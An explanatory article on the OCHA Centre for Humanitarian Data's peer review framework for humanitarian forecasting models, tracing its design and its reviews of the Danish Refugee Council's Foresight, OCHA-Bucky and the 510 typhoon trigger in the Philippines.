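# The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's peer review framework for predictive models

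## Why the Centre set up the review and how its steps work

The Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response is a voluntary process in which outside experts examine models that forecast displacement, storms, drought, conflict or disease for aid agencies. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), runs it. OCHA founded the Centre in The Hague in 2017 to increase the use and impact of data in the humanitarian sector, according to *The Centre's New Strategy*. An organisation that submits a model is the "client", and the Centre staff member who runs the review and links the client with the reviewers is the "moderator".

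Much of the interest in such models comes from anticipatory action, which is aid that agencies plan and fund in advance and release on a forecast, before the disaster has had its full effect. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Science*, such a scheme has three parts: a trigger based on a forecast, an agreed plan of action, and money arranged beforehand. The trigger is a pre-agreed rule, usually a forecast passing a threshold, that releases the money and starts the aid. The trigger in UN OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022), for example, releases aid when a seasonal forecast gives a high enough probability of below-average rain over a large enough area. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which pays for OCHA's anticipatory action, has released over $100 million since 2020 on triggers that the Centre and OCHA offices developed.

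When funding depends on a forecast, a false positive (a predicted crisis that does not come) can send scarce funds to the wrong place, and a false negative (a crisis the model fails to predict) leaves people without early help they could have had. The lead time, the time between a forecast and the event it forecasts, can also be long. For example, CERF money for drought in Niger can be released as early as six months before the rainy season, according to *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (Anticipatory Action Working Group, Niger, 2023).

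### From a workshop to a draft

The push for a review came from a workshop that the Centre held in The Hague on 11 and 12 April 2019, with 30 people from 15 organisations. Six organisations presented their work. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, was trying to predict movement from Somalia into Ethiopia and had learned from interviews with people who were leaving that the price of goats was a leading indicator. The World Bank was testing a famine-risk model in five countries. The workshop's report, the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), describes most of the models presented as pilots in need of further validation. Participants listed the lack of peer review as a gap, and some suggested that the Centre offer validation and peer review as a service.

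The Humanitarian Data Science and Ethics Group (DSEG), which is separate from the Centre, had also been working towards peer review. It explains in *A framework for the ethical use of advanced data science methods* that its guidance began as help for data scientists who wanted their peers to check their work, and that members then saw a need to add ethical and practical questions. The group credits the Centre with taking its plans for a peer-review mechanism forward.

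In September 2019, the Centre for Humanitarian Data published a consultation draft of *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response*. It opens with three reasons why a model's output often fails to lead to timely and appropriate aid. An example of each had come up at the workshop.

- **Technical rigour.** The sector had no common standard or mechanism for assessing it. Save the Children, for one, had told the workshop that its prototype predicted the duration and scale of displacement by conflict with 75% accuracy. An outsider can do little with such a number without an agreed way of testing it.
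- **Ethics.** Technical specialists often led the development of models, and they might not think through the consequences of a false positive or a false negative. Workshop participants accepted that their institutions lacked the mechanisms and the depth of expertise to identify and track ethical choices. They worried in particular about "ossification", the tendency of an algorithm to learn the present state of the world, past mistakes included, and make it harder to change.
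- **Relevance.** Decision-makers might be unable to act on an output because of their mandate, their policies or their resources. On the workshop's second day, groups took a real forecast of poor rains in the Horn of Africa and asked what aid agencies should do about it. They ended up debating why the existing forecasts had not been enough to make anyone act, and whether a new model should predict hunger, displacement or the number of people in need.

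Dani Poole, one of the Centre's 2019 Data Fellows, designed the review, drawing on experience of academic peer review. In June and July, Poole interviewed more than 20 data scientists, researchers, ethicists and decision-makers, and looked for procedures to borrow. Examples included biomedical researchers' checklists for reporting machine-learning models and the reporting requirements for insurance companies that proposed rates based on predictive models. Another was the Ethical Matrix, devised by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, a table that sets the people affected by a model against the ways it could fail or harm them. O'Neil helped to adapt it. In an account for the Centre, Poole reports hearing in the interviews that the sector needed careful assessment of ethics and of whether anyone could act on a model, more than another technical check. Poole also wanted organisations to share their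 cleaned data and code, and suggested an open repository of review results and a journal.

### The draft of September 2019

The first of the draft's three steps was a readiness assessment. Within seven days of a request, the moderator would hold a call with the client to establish whether the model fitted the Centre's work and whether a review was feasible. They would go through nine items, including what the model predicts and by what techniques, who paid for it, what action its output would inform, what ethical concerns were already apparent, and whether reviewers would have access to the code and data. A client whose model fell short would get a report on what to fix.

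The review proper came next, on three criteria, with a separate expert for each. The technical reviewer would go through the code and documentation with a checklist that ran from the dates and quality of the data to the handling of missing values, and would reproduce the results where possible. The ethical reviewer would fill in the Ethical Matrix together with the client. The third expert, the humanitarian relevance reviewer, had to know the sector and the context in which the model would be used, and worked from a Humanitarian Relevance Checklist of 11 items under four headings:

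| Heading | Sample questions, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Model output | Does the output fit the recipient government's policy and the established triggers? Has anyone checked it against conditions on the ground? |
| Timeliness | How often does the client update the output, and how long is the lag between output and action? |
| Impact | Does a funding mechanism use the output? Do people in the area have the capacity to act on it? |
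| Coordination | Do competing models exist? Has the client tried to arrive at a single, consistent message for decision-makers? |

The answers to most of these questions don't depend on how accurate the model is. A drought forecast could be right every year and still fail on local capacity or funding, so the draft separated relevance from technical quality.

In the last step, the moderator would bring the reviewers together, write up their findings and send the results to the client. The Centre estimated that the whole process would take one to two months, depending on the completeness and quality of the client's submission. Each expert had three business days to accept an invitation to review, and the moderator had up to a week to find all three reviewers.

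### The five steps of March 2020

The Centre then tried the draft on models from the Danish Refugee Council and 510, the data and digital team of the Netherlands Red Cross. Although the draft had given relevance its own reviewer, the Centre wrote on 30 March 2020 that the process had focused too much on technical documentation and risked overlooking some of the issues that matter most for decisions. It also wanted a simpler process, so that more organisations would submit models and neither clients nor reviewers would waste time. The Centre released the redesigned framework in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials were receiving many epidemic projections.

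The new version has five steps, and each ends in a standard document.

| Step | Who acts | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model submission | Client, guided by the moderator | The client's knowledge and records of the model | Model Card |
| Technical review | Technical reviewer | Model Card | Model Evaluation Matrix |
| Implementation plan submission | Client | The intended use of the model's output | Implementation Plan |
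| Ethical review | Ethical reviewer | Implementation Plan | Ethical Matrix, with recommendations |
| Final report | Moderator, with the reviewers | Findings of both reviews | Model Report |

The Model Card is a form in which the client describes the model's intended use, development, evaluation and operational readiness. The Model Evaluation Matrix is the technical reviewer's table of strengths and weaknesses, with one row for each part of the card. In the Implementation Plan, which the Centre called the Implementation Card in March 2020, the client sets out what action the model's output will trigger or inform. The Model Report is the Centre's summary of findings and recommendations. The client can be more than one organisation, because the people who build a model are often not the people who will act on it. For instance, 510 built the typhoon model behind OCHA's scheme in the Philippines,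 as its *Typhoon impact model* (2022) explains.

The ethical review comes after the Implementation Plan because reviewers cannot judge whom a forecast might harm without knowing how it will be used. A model that is still exploratory has no such plan, so it leaves the process after the technical review. The Danish Refugee Council's displacement model did so in 2020, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model*, and the ethical review was to follow once the model was ready for use. Under the 2019 draft, all three reviewers would have started at the same time, using whatever the client could tell them about future use.

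The redesign removed the humanitarian relevance reviewer and divided the job among several places. Part of it is now in the Model Card, under operational readiness, where the client answers first and the technical reviewer then comments. The questions about action moved to the Implementation Plan. When the Centre restated the sector's problems in *How can my organization ensure responsible data practice*, it no longer listed relevance separately. It grouped "technical rigor and operational readiness" together as lacking a standard, and added a new problem, the lack of a common standard for documenting models and their intended use. In 2019 the Centre asked for technical reviewers with expertise in data science and statistics; its later call asks for expertise in data science or statistics "and their application in the relevant context".

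The framework dropped the specialist relevance reviewer of 2019 but kept the criterion. Poirier's *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics* still lists operational readiness as one of the three aspects of a model that the framework covers, along with technical rigour and ethics. Dropping the reviewer had a drawback, because that person was there to supply humanitarian context from outside the client's organisation. *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), a record of workshops that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with the Centre's team, includes the observation that reviewers may have the technical and ethical expertise but lack the client's humanitarian context.

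The later versions look like revisions of the 2020 design. The Centre updated the framework in May 2021 and added a one-line note to its earlier posts that gives the date but doesn't list the changes. When the Centre listed the framework in its resource library in August 2022, the aim was still to create standards and processes for the use of models. AmeriGEOSS's *Repository for PDF files*, a 2025 copy of the Centre's file list, has a single framework document, with 2020 in its file name and "rev. 2" in its description. The set of documents also changed little. By January 2023 it consisted of the four templates from March 2020, one of them renamed, and the Model Report.

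### Reviewers, clients and the right to publish

Reviewers are unpaid. The 2019 draft provided for a pool of experts from which the moderator would choose by availability and skills, but the Centre did not open a call for applications until 5 May 2021. Before then, it had turned to UNHCR's innovation team, which had built its own displacement model, to review the Danish Refugee Council's model. The call sought only technical and ethical reviewers. CAMRI's *Doug Specht joins OCHA panel of Humanitarian Data experts* announced the recruitment of Specht, who joined mainly to examine ethical implications. Reviewers are not anonymous. The draft required them to sign their reviews, and Partnership on AI found that some might be nervous about presenting criticism to a client face to face.

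In 2019 the Centre barred reviewers from assessing models submitted by their own organisation, and in 2021 it extended the bar to any other potential conflict of interest. The rule does not cover the moderator, who is a member of the Centre's staff. That matters because the Centre also builds models. In September 2019 it announced modelling and quality assurance as two parts of the same new programme. Its analysts developed the model behind the Burkina Faso drought trigger, so the independence of that review depended entirely on the outside experts.

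From the start, the client decided whether to publish the results of a review. Under the 2019 draft, the moderator would send the results privately to the client, which could revise its submission in response and would have the final say on whether some or all of the findings became public. Clients could also ask for their code and documents to stay confidential. Little seems to have changed by January 2023. Partnership on AI describes moderators who hope the client will agree to publish at the end of a review, and clients who find publication hard to justify because the risk is high and the perceived reward low. This account comes from workshops and describes practice rather than a written rule, but it would make little sense if the Centre could publish without the client's agreement.

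A client also doesn't have to change anything in response to its review, whereas an academic journal can refuse a paper until its author has dealt with the referees' objections. Poirier describes the framework's purpose as advisory support, and the rules fit that description because a client that dislikes its review can go on using the model and keep the findings private.

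## Technical review, and the models from the Danish Refugee Council and Johns Hopkins

A technical review starts from the client's Model Card. Every client fills in the same form, partly because the Centre for Humanitarian Data wanted people to be able to compare one model with another. These are the questions in each part:

| Part of the card | What the client has to answer, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
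| Intended use | When should the output be reliable, and when might it not be? What are the model's limits? What does the output represent? |
| Model development | Which data did the developers use, how good are they, and how did the developers treat gaps? What does the model assume, and what are the steps of the analysis? |
| Model evaluation | Do similar models or earlier reviews exist? Which benchmark and error measures did the developers choose? How does accuracy change with lead time? What happens after a false positive or a false negative? |
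| Operational readiness | Is the model ready for use, and who keeps it up to date? Did aid workers help to develop it, and has anyone used it in a crisis? What harm would a wrong forecast do? |

The technical reviewer responds part by part on the Model Evaluation Matrix, which also has a column for recommended actions. Partnership on AI found that reviewers have little information beyond what the client submits, and that a client may leave out facts that reflect badly on it. The moderator is supposed to press the client for those facts. Reviewers may also be unsure whether the Centre expects them to run the model's code.

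### How Foresight makes a forecast

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020) for Foresight is a good example of a completed form. The Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation, built Foresight with IBM to predict how many people from a given country will be displaced, at home or abroad, one to three years ahead. In July 2020, the card covered Afghanistan and Myanmar. The developers expected headquarters to use the forecasts to choose priorities and lobby donors, and country offices to use them in their annual plans.

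Foresight uses 148 indicators from 18 open sources, including the World Bank, UN agencies and databases of armed conflict. The forecast combines the outputs of two gradient-boosted tree models. A decision tree arrives at a number by splitting the data again and again, for example by whether conflict deaths are above a certain level. Gradient boosting adds trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors that the earlier ones left. The developers train separate models for each lead time:

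y(t + h) = f(x(t))

Here x(t) stands for a country's indicators in year t, and y(t + h) is the number of displaced people h years later.

Many indicators arrive years late. Where an indicator has enough history, the developers project it forward from its past values, so some of the model's inputs are themselves forecasts. They acknowledged on the card that national totals can miss local crises, and that the model assumes past relationships will continue to hold. They left out where within a country displacement would happen and where people would go, partly on ethical grounds, and accepted that this made the model less useful for operations.

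Users can also test scenarios, such as a rise in conflict. To make this possible, the developers used a linear regression to estimate the effect of each group of indicators. Some of the estimates for Afghanistan and Myanmar were not statistically significant, so they replaced each of these with an estimate from 25 countries with a history of displacement.

### Foresight's accuracy

The developers measured accuracy by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a share of the true number:

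MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |A − F| / A

A is the actual number of displaced people, F is the forecast, and the sum runs over n forecasts. If 2 million people are displaced and the forecast was 1.8 million, the error is 10%.

To test the model, the developers trained it on data from 1995 to 2009 and had it predict 2010, then trained it on data up to 2010 and had it predict 2011, and so on. They compared the results with a simple rule, that next year's number will equal last year's. The rule is hard to beat because most people who are displaced in one year are still displaced in the next. The card has these errors for 2010–2015:

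| Lead time | Afghanistan, Foresight | Afghanistan, simple rule | Myanmar, Foresight | Myanmar, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 years | 5.7% | 4.9% | 15.8% | 19.0% |
| 3 years | 7.6% | 8.0% | 20.0% | 22.2% |

For Afghanistan, Foresight's errors were small, but about the same as those of the rule, which needs no model. Foresight was less accurate for Myanmar but more useful there, because its one-year error was little more than half the rule's. Most of that advantage was gone by the third year. Each figure is an average over only a handful of years, so a difference of a few tenths of a point isn't meaningful.

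The developers also reported one-year results for the longer period 2010–2019, which are better for the model. Its error was 8% for Afghanistan against 11.2% for the rule, and 10% for Myanmar against 15.4%. If every year counts equally, the Afghan averages imply that in 2016–2019 the rule was off by about 17.5% and Foresight by about 10%. The model seems to have improved on the rule once Afghan displacement began to change faster.

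A low average error can hide a very large error in a single year. Nair, Madsen and Kjærum (2023), who helped develop Foresight, concede in *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* that it would have missed the flight of close to a million Rohingya from Myanmar in 2017.

### What UNHCR's reviewers found

The reviewers came from UNHCR's innovation team, whose Jetson model for Somalia was the only similar one that the developers had named on the card. The Centre's staff led a discussion between the two teams and summarised the result in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2020). Its main points are these:

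| Part of the card | Strengths | Weaknesses | Recommended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Clear about its limits; can inform national-level response | Unsuited to targeted or real-time decisions; uses still unexplored | Show what the model adds for a specific use |
| Model development | Covers factors from several sectors | Late indicators; poor displacement data | Document the training and test data clearly; score forecasts by decision-makers' tolerance of risk |
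| Model evaluation | "Strong evaluation metrics" for long-running crises such as Afghanistan; automatic updates | Forecasts need better explanation | Compare with a simple linear model; test how much each predictor matters |
| Operational readiness | Can support national, regional and global planning | Inputs sometimes out of date; assumes past conditions will continue | Test more countries, including sudden crises; write guidelines for wrong forecasts |

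The praise for the Afghan results is hard to reconcile with the card. Foresight had added least in Afghanistan in 2010–2015, and the matrix doesn't mention the simple rule, although the card listed the rule's errors beside the model's. The results for Myanmar at one year, or for Afghanistan over the longer period, would have supported the model better.

The reviewers asked for a comparison with a linear forecast, which was an important test of whether the model was worth having. Where displacement grows steadily, a straight line through past numbers is harder to beat than a forecast of no change. It's not clear that the developers made the comparison. Nair and colleagues write that they tried a range of model types and that gradient-boosted trees did best overall. They call the no-change forecast "very competitive" for countries such as Afghanistan, but give no error for a linear forecast.

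The reviewers also had good reason to ask for clearer documentation of the tests. The developers gave 2018 as the latest year of displacement data but reported results up to 2019. They tuned the model's settings by trying many combinations, but did not state which years they used. If they tested on the same years, the errors on the card would be too low. The request for a different score was also sensible, because MAPE treats a forecast that is 10% too low the same as one that is 10% too high, while a missed surge may be much worse for an aid agency than a false alarm.

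The reviewers missed one gap in the evaluation. Each forecast came with a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true number 19 times out of 20, but the developers wrote that they had no feasible way to evaluate it. A rough check would have been to count how often the true number fell inside the range in past years, but the matrix does not mention this. According to Nair and colleagues, the developers later replaced the method because errors differed so much between countries, and they still had too little data to judge the new ranges.

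The reviewers took the "automatic updates" in the strengths column from the card, where the developers had written that the model updates itself where possible. Nair and colleagues later reported that staff had to manage updates by hand, since few sources publish data in a form that a program can fetch. The reviewers probably could not have known this from the card.

### Why the review stopped, and what became of Foresight

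The Centre for Humanitarian Data classed Foresight as exploratory because nobody had yet defined what actions its forecasts would lead to, so its review stopped at this point. The Centre promised a final report and the postponed ethical review.

The label was already a little out of date. The developers had stated on the card that Foresight was ready to deploy with minor work but not in active use. By August 2020, the Danish Refugee Council had used it to estimate how many people COVID-19 would displace in the Sahel, and The Guardian had covered the result. Nair and colleagues date its deployment to early 2020. They report that it had about 100 monthly users, grew from two countries to more than 25, and informed strategic reviews in seven country operations, where staff decide on response plans, budgets and local staffing.

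Neither the ethical review nor the final report seems to have followed. The Model Reports in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Articles Posted by Predictive Analytics Team* do not include one under Foresight's name. Because Foresight informs strategy, it may never trigger a specific action, so the condition for its delayed ethical review may never be met even while its forecasts affect where money and staff go.

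Alexander Kjærum of the Danish Refugee Council said in an interview carried by PreventionWeb that his team had worried that governments might use migration forecasts to close borders. The team therefore chose to forecast forced displacement, which was closer to the organisation's mandate. This was a serious attempt to address the ethical problem, but the developers made it themselves, and no outside ethicist seems to have examined it for the Centre.

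The partial review helped Foresight's reputation. In *Understanding Enablers and Barriers for Deploying AI/ML in Humanitarian Organizations*, Kbah and Gralla (2023) studied public documents about the model and counted UNHCR's review among the evaluations that had built trust in it. Nair and colleagues list the Centre's review as one of three evaluations and say it covered ethical concerns. The full framework does cover them, but the two steps that Foresight went through do not.

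Later figures on accuracy are mixed. The Danish Refugee Council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023) puts the average error of 188 forecasts at 19%, about twice the one-year errors on the card, although half were within 10%. About 60% of the forecasts were too low. Some were probably retrospective tests rather than forecasts made in advance, because the organisation's *Global Displacement Forecast Report 2023* (2023) counts 214 forecasts for 26 countries, or about eight per country, for a model that had been in use for three years.

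The same report shows why errors of this size matter. It predicts 1.9 million more displaced people across the 26 countries in 2023, an increase of only 2% on an estimated 95 million. Errors in different countries partly cancel out in the total, but a general tendency to predict too low does not. For Myanmar, where internal displacement had risen by more than a million people in 2022, Foresight predicted an increase of 350,000 in 2023, while the UN expected 1.4 million.

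Nair and colleagues compared Foresight's forecasts with the expert projections in the UN's humanitarian response plans, which aid agencies would otherwise use. Foresight was more accurate in 9 of the 13 countries for which the plans had numbers. This comparison is the best evidence that Foresight adds something, and it is closer than anything on the card to what the reviewers had asked for under "intended use".

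The Danish Refugee Council still uses Foresight. Its *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) has the same 148 indicators and 18 sources as the 2020 card. The council now uses the forecasts for public advocacy as well as planning. In April 2026, it warned that 4.2 million more people would be displaced by the end of 2027, and Reuters' *Danish Refugee Council warns 4 million more face displacement as aid drops* (2026) linked the warning to donors' cuts. The figure excludes people fleeing the war in the Middle East because the data stop at the end of 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Aid group warns forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million by 2027* (2026).

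The organisation has also moved towards forecasts that trigger specific actions. In slides from December 2020, the Danish Refugee Council planned to develop Foresight to forecast displacement within countries three to six months ahead. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Danish Refugee Council* (2026) describes a grant for a two-year project in Nigeria and Colombia that will tie forecasts three to four months ahead to responses agreed in advance. The description doesn't mention Foresight, but whichever model the project uses, the planned responses will be defined well enough for an ethical review.

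### OCHA-Bucky and the Johns Hopkins partnership

While UNHCR was reviewing Foresight, the Centre was building its own model. In March 2020, it began work with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory on OCHA-Bucky, a COVID-19 model for countries in humanitarian crisis, adapted from the laboratory's model for the United States. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2020) released OCHA-Bucky that October, with forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths two or four weeks ahead. The six pilot countries were Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan.

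The Centre kept the forecasts short because conditions changed quickly and OCHA's country offices had asked for short-term forecasts. In Somalia, each infected person at first passed the virus to about three others, but by late April the number was much lower, and projections from February and March no longer applied. The model also produced figures below national level, since a national total is little help in deciding where to act. In Iraq, the subnational figures showed that a national rise came mostly from Baghdad and a few governorates in the north-east.

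OCHA-Bucky is an SEIR model, which moves people through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. According to the methodology that the Centre for Humanitarian Data published with the model, it does this for each age group in each district. The model divides infectious people into those with no symptoms, mild symptoms or severe symptoms, and some of the severe cases die. Infection spreads between districts in proportion to the strength of their links. The developers had no mobile-phone data, so they estimated the links from roads, vehicle ownership and distance. They ran the model many times with slightly different inputs to get a range of outcomes.

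Two adjustments were meant to fit the model to poorer countries. The first raises the share of severe cases where many people are short of food or cook indoors with solid fuel:

severe share = η × [(1 − ν) + V × ν]

Here η is the usual share for an age group, ν is the vulnerable fraction of the district's population, and V is how much more likely a vulnerable person is to fall severely ill. If 40% of people are vulnerable and their risk is 1.5 times the usual, the severe share rises by 20%.

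The other adjustment estimates how many cases the authorities miss. The developers divided the death rate they expected from a population's age structure by the death rate among reported cases. If they expected 0.5% of patients to die and 5% of reported patients had died, they inferred that the authorities were finding one case in ten. This works only if death records are fairly complete. Where many deaths also go unrecorded, the model will underestimate the epidemic.

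An outside epidemiologist could have questioned OCHA-Bucky's parameter estimates and its treatment of control measures. When the Centre released the model, it wrote that OCHA-Bucky estimated its main parameters below national level. According to the methodology, however, the developers estimated both the reporting rate and the speed of spread from national data, and often divided provincial case counts among districts by population. The model also treated control measures crudely: any one general measure, such as masks or smaller gatherings, cut transmission by 40%, any two by 60%, and any three or more by 70%.

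The Centre does not seem to have published any measurements of the model's accuracy, and the methodology gives no error rates. European Data Portal's *OCHA-Bucky* mentions that speakers at the launch evaluated some initial results, but gives no numbers. The model's outputs include reported cases, so anyone could have tested it by comparing them with the official count a few weeks later.

The closest thing to a result comes from Lowcock and Shah (2021). Lowcock headed OCHA, and Shah headed the Rockefeller Foundation, one of the model's funders. They recall that early models had predicted a peak of up to 520,000 cases a day in Afghanistan by the beginning of summer 2020, and they call OCHA-Bucky's forecast "more realistic". This is weak evidence, because both had a stake in the model, and a forecast made four weeks ahead from recent data should beat one made months ahead at the start of a pandemic.

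The Rockefeller Foundation's *On the Frontline in Fragile Countries* describes a year-long grant of $500,000 from 1 May 2020, under which OCHA collected data and the Johns Hopkins laboratory created the models. The grant also supported the peer review process, but there is no evidence that Johns Hopkins helped to run the reviews. When the Centre for Humanitarian Data (2020) announced its partnership with the foundation, it named the laboratory as its modelling partner and described peer review separately, as a process that the Centre had set up itself.

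At the launch on 28 October 2020, the Centre announced that it was submitting OCHA-Bucky for an independent technical and ethical review under its own framework. It had been working with the six country offices on the model since July, so any review would come after the forecasts were in use. A catalogue record for the Centre's *OCHA-Bucky-Model-Card.pdf* (2020) shows that it posted the Model Card on 25 November and updated it on 16 December. The Centre does not seem to have published anything from the later steps, as the team's posts include no evaluation matrix, ethical review or Model Report. It's unclear whether the outside experts finished their work.

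## Review of how a model will be used and whom it could harm

The ethical review follows the Implementation Plan because whether a wrong forecast does harm depends on what people do with it. If a typhoon forecast releases cash to poor households and the storm then turns away, they still have the cash. But if agencies use the forecast to move staff and supplies to one province and the storm hits another, people there wait longer for help.

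The plan has to be specific enough for a reviewer to follow an error in the forecast through to the people it affects. The ethical reviewer of 510's typhoon model found several gaps in its plan, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2022) on that model gives a good idea of what such a plan needs to cover:

- who will get aid, and by what criteria
- how far the decision to act depends on the model, and what else counts
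- how much lead time the agencies need, allowing for the hours it takes to run the forecast
- what the agencies will do if the model fails

Partnership on AI found that clients may be wary of this document because it could expose weaknesses in their procedures that go beyond the model.

### How the Ethical Matrix works

The reviewer uses the Ethical Matrix to get from the plan to a set of recommendations. Cathy O'Neil, who devised the matrix, and her algorithm-auditing firm, ORCAA, also contributed to the 2020 version of the framework. The Centre for Humanitarian Data set out five steps for the reviewer:

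1. **List the stakeholders.** These are the rows of the table. The template in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's 2019 draft had the modeller, the affected population, the decision-maker, OCHA, the host government, the donor, and international and other NGOs.
2. **List the ways the model could fail.** These are the columns. The 2019 template had inaccuracy, false positives, false negatives, transparency, bias and "gaming", where people manipulate the inputs to get the result they want. Poirier mentions a later list of 17 possible issues.
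3. **Fill in the cells.** Each cell describes what one failure would mean for one group.
4. **Colour the cells by priority.** The 2019 key had three levels: good, worrisome and bad.
5. **Recommend remedies.** The aim is to bring the overall balance of consequences to an acceptable level.

The three example cells below use facts from the typhoon case, but their wording and colours are not the reviewer's.

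| Stakeholder and failure | Consequence | Colour | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected population, false negative | The storm destroys homes before any cash arrives | Bad | Plan what to do when the model misses a storm |
| Donor, false positive | Up to $7.5 million goes out for a storm that misses | Worrisome | Choose aid that is useful even without a storm |
| Affected population, bias | Coarse poverty data hide some of the poorest people, who then get less help | Worrisome | Use more detailed data and explain how much weight each factor has |

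The method makes a reviewer consider each group separately, but it has no rule for weighing a bad cell against several good ones, or for deciding when the balance is acceptable. The reviewers also chose very different column headings. The summary for the typhoon model has eight, most of them about data and forecasting. The Burkina Faso summary has 11, including neutrality and accountability to local people, and the Niger summary has four. A short list of concerns may therefore reflect the reviewer's choice of headings more than the safety of the scheme.

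### The typhoon model in the Philippines

The typhoon model was the first trigger in an OCHA framework to go through the review. Like Foresight, it uses gradient-boosted trees, in this case to predict the percentage of houses in each municipality that a typhoon will severely damage. *Towards a global impact-based forecasting model for tropical cyclones* (Kooshki Forooshani, van den Homberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that 510 trained the model on 39 typhoons from 2006 to 2020, with 36 inputs on the storm and the vulnerability of each place.

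For an approaching storm, the model uses a set of possible tracks from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, so its output is a probability. The trigger has this form:

P(N ≥ t) ≥ p

N is the number of severely damaged homes, t is the damage threshold, and p is the required probability. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, t was 5,000 homes in the 2021–2022 plan. If the forecast met these conditions, CERF would release up to $7.5 million, and agencies would give cash to more than 250,000 people in the Bicol and Eastern Visayas regions, or about $30 a person.

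The Centre had helped design this trigger. It recommended 510's model because the Red Cross already used it, it was free and open source, and 510 kept improving it. The Centre then worked with 510 and OCHA's Philippine office on the thresholds.

Daniela Gawehns, a doctoral student at Leiden University, completed the technical review in October 2021. Gawehns praised the clear account of the model's use, data and limits. 510 had compared the model on six measures of accuracy with a damage curve, a simpler method of estimating damage. Most of the weaknesses were gaps in the explanation, and 510 answered them in February 2022. The Centre for Humanitarian Data published both sides:

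| Reviewer's question, in paraphrase | 510's reply, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | The trigger counts houses instead of using percentages because the count shows the scale of the disaster |
| What happens if Facebook's data on settlements become unavailable? | Other population maps exist |
| What do the plots of predicted and actual damage mean? | The outliers come mainly from Typhoon Haiyan, whose storm surge the model does not capture |
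| When does the model run? | When a typhoon is in the Philippines' area of responsibility and strong enough for the European forecasts to include it |

The first reply doesn't answer the question. The third is more worrying, because early aid matters most in storms like Haiyan. Gawehns also asked 510 to state how much error was acceptable in a single storm, to compare the model with whatever method the Philippine authorities used, and to keep a list of the input data for each version.

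Gawehns did not check the code in detail, although it was public. The published recommendations also leave out a more basic check, which is to test the model on forecasts. According to *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*, a page from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, the model beat the damage curve on historical typhoons, but in operation it has to use forecasts instead of recorded data. A test on recorded storms shows how well the model turns wind and rain into damage, but not how often the trigger would work three days ahead.

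Later research suggests that the difference is large. *Evaluating impact-based forecasting models for tropical cyclone anticipatory action* (2025) applied a machine-learning model to Typhoon Kammuri of 2019. Humanitarian agencies had developed the model, apparently 510's, for the Philippines. It triggered action 81 hours before landfall but identified only 3% of the municipalities that the storm affected, and 75% of its warnings were false. A simple damage curve identified 17%, and 40% of its warnings were false. This was one storm with an unusually uncertain forecast, so the result doesn't show that the simple method is better in general, but it does support Gawehns's request for results storm by storm.

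Anulekha Nandi, a doctoral researcher at the London School of Economics, completed the ethical review in November 2021 and updated it in July 2022. On fairness, Nandi noted that the Implementation Plan prioritised people by poverty, gender and building material, while the model used poverty, building type and the hazard. The poverty data weren't broken down enough to check who might lose out, and the relative weight of each factor was unclear.

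Nandi's other main concern was timing. For Typhoon Phanfone in 2019, the model had reached the trigger only 12 hours before landfall, too late for any action. For Typhoon Goni in 2020, it had not predicted an extreme event until a few hours before. Nandi recommended that the plan should say how much of the decision depended on the model and what agencies would do if it failed. (In one sentence of the Model Report, the model "does perform well" when a storm strengthens rapidly. The context shows that a "not" is missing.)

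### Typhoon Rai

OCHA's scheme failed in its first season. In December 2021, Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes, killed hundreds of people and displaced millions, but the forecasts never reached the trigger. The cause was rapid intensification, a sudden rise in a storm's wind speed, which happened less than 24 hours before landfall for both Rai and Typhoon Goni. According to UNDRR, agencies need at least 72 hours to start the planned aid, so the trigger had to rely on forecasts of a much weaker storm.

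Meteorologists still find rapid intensification hard to forecast because they do not fully understand its physics, so a better damage model would not have solved the problem. The review recommended that OCHA plan for rapid intensification, since it might occur routinely and neither the framework nor the Implementation Plan dealt with it directly.

The danger was known before Rai. A member of 510's staff described the failure over Goni in Anticipation Hub's *Impact Based Forecasting for typhoons in the Philippines*, written while the team was preparing the model for OCHA. Nandi's published finding on false negatives also cites Goni and not Rai, so it may date from the first version of the review, a month before Rai struck. The plan had already been in force for about two months by then.

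### What changed after the typhoon review

510 began work on adding storm-track forecasts from other sources. This could help with storms whose paths are uncertain, but it would probably have made little difference for Rai, because none of the available models had forecast its intensification in time. In March 2022, OCHA's partners held their own review of the scheme, and OCHA extended it to a third region, Caraga, according to OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines 2024*. That September, the agencies rehearsed an activation.

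Researchers from 510, the Centre and the ISI Foundation also built a successor to the model. It first predicts whether a storm will destroy more than 10% of the houses in a place, and then estimates the percentage. In tests on past typhoons, it missed fewer cases of heavy damage and gave fewer false alarms. Kooshki Forooshani and colleagues caution that its accuracy is still limited by the accuracy of the storm forecast it uses.

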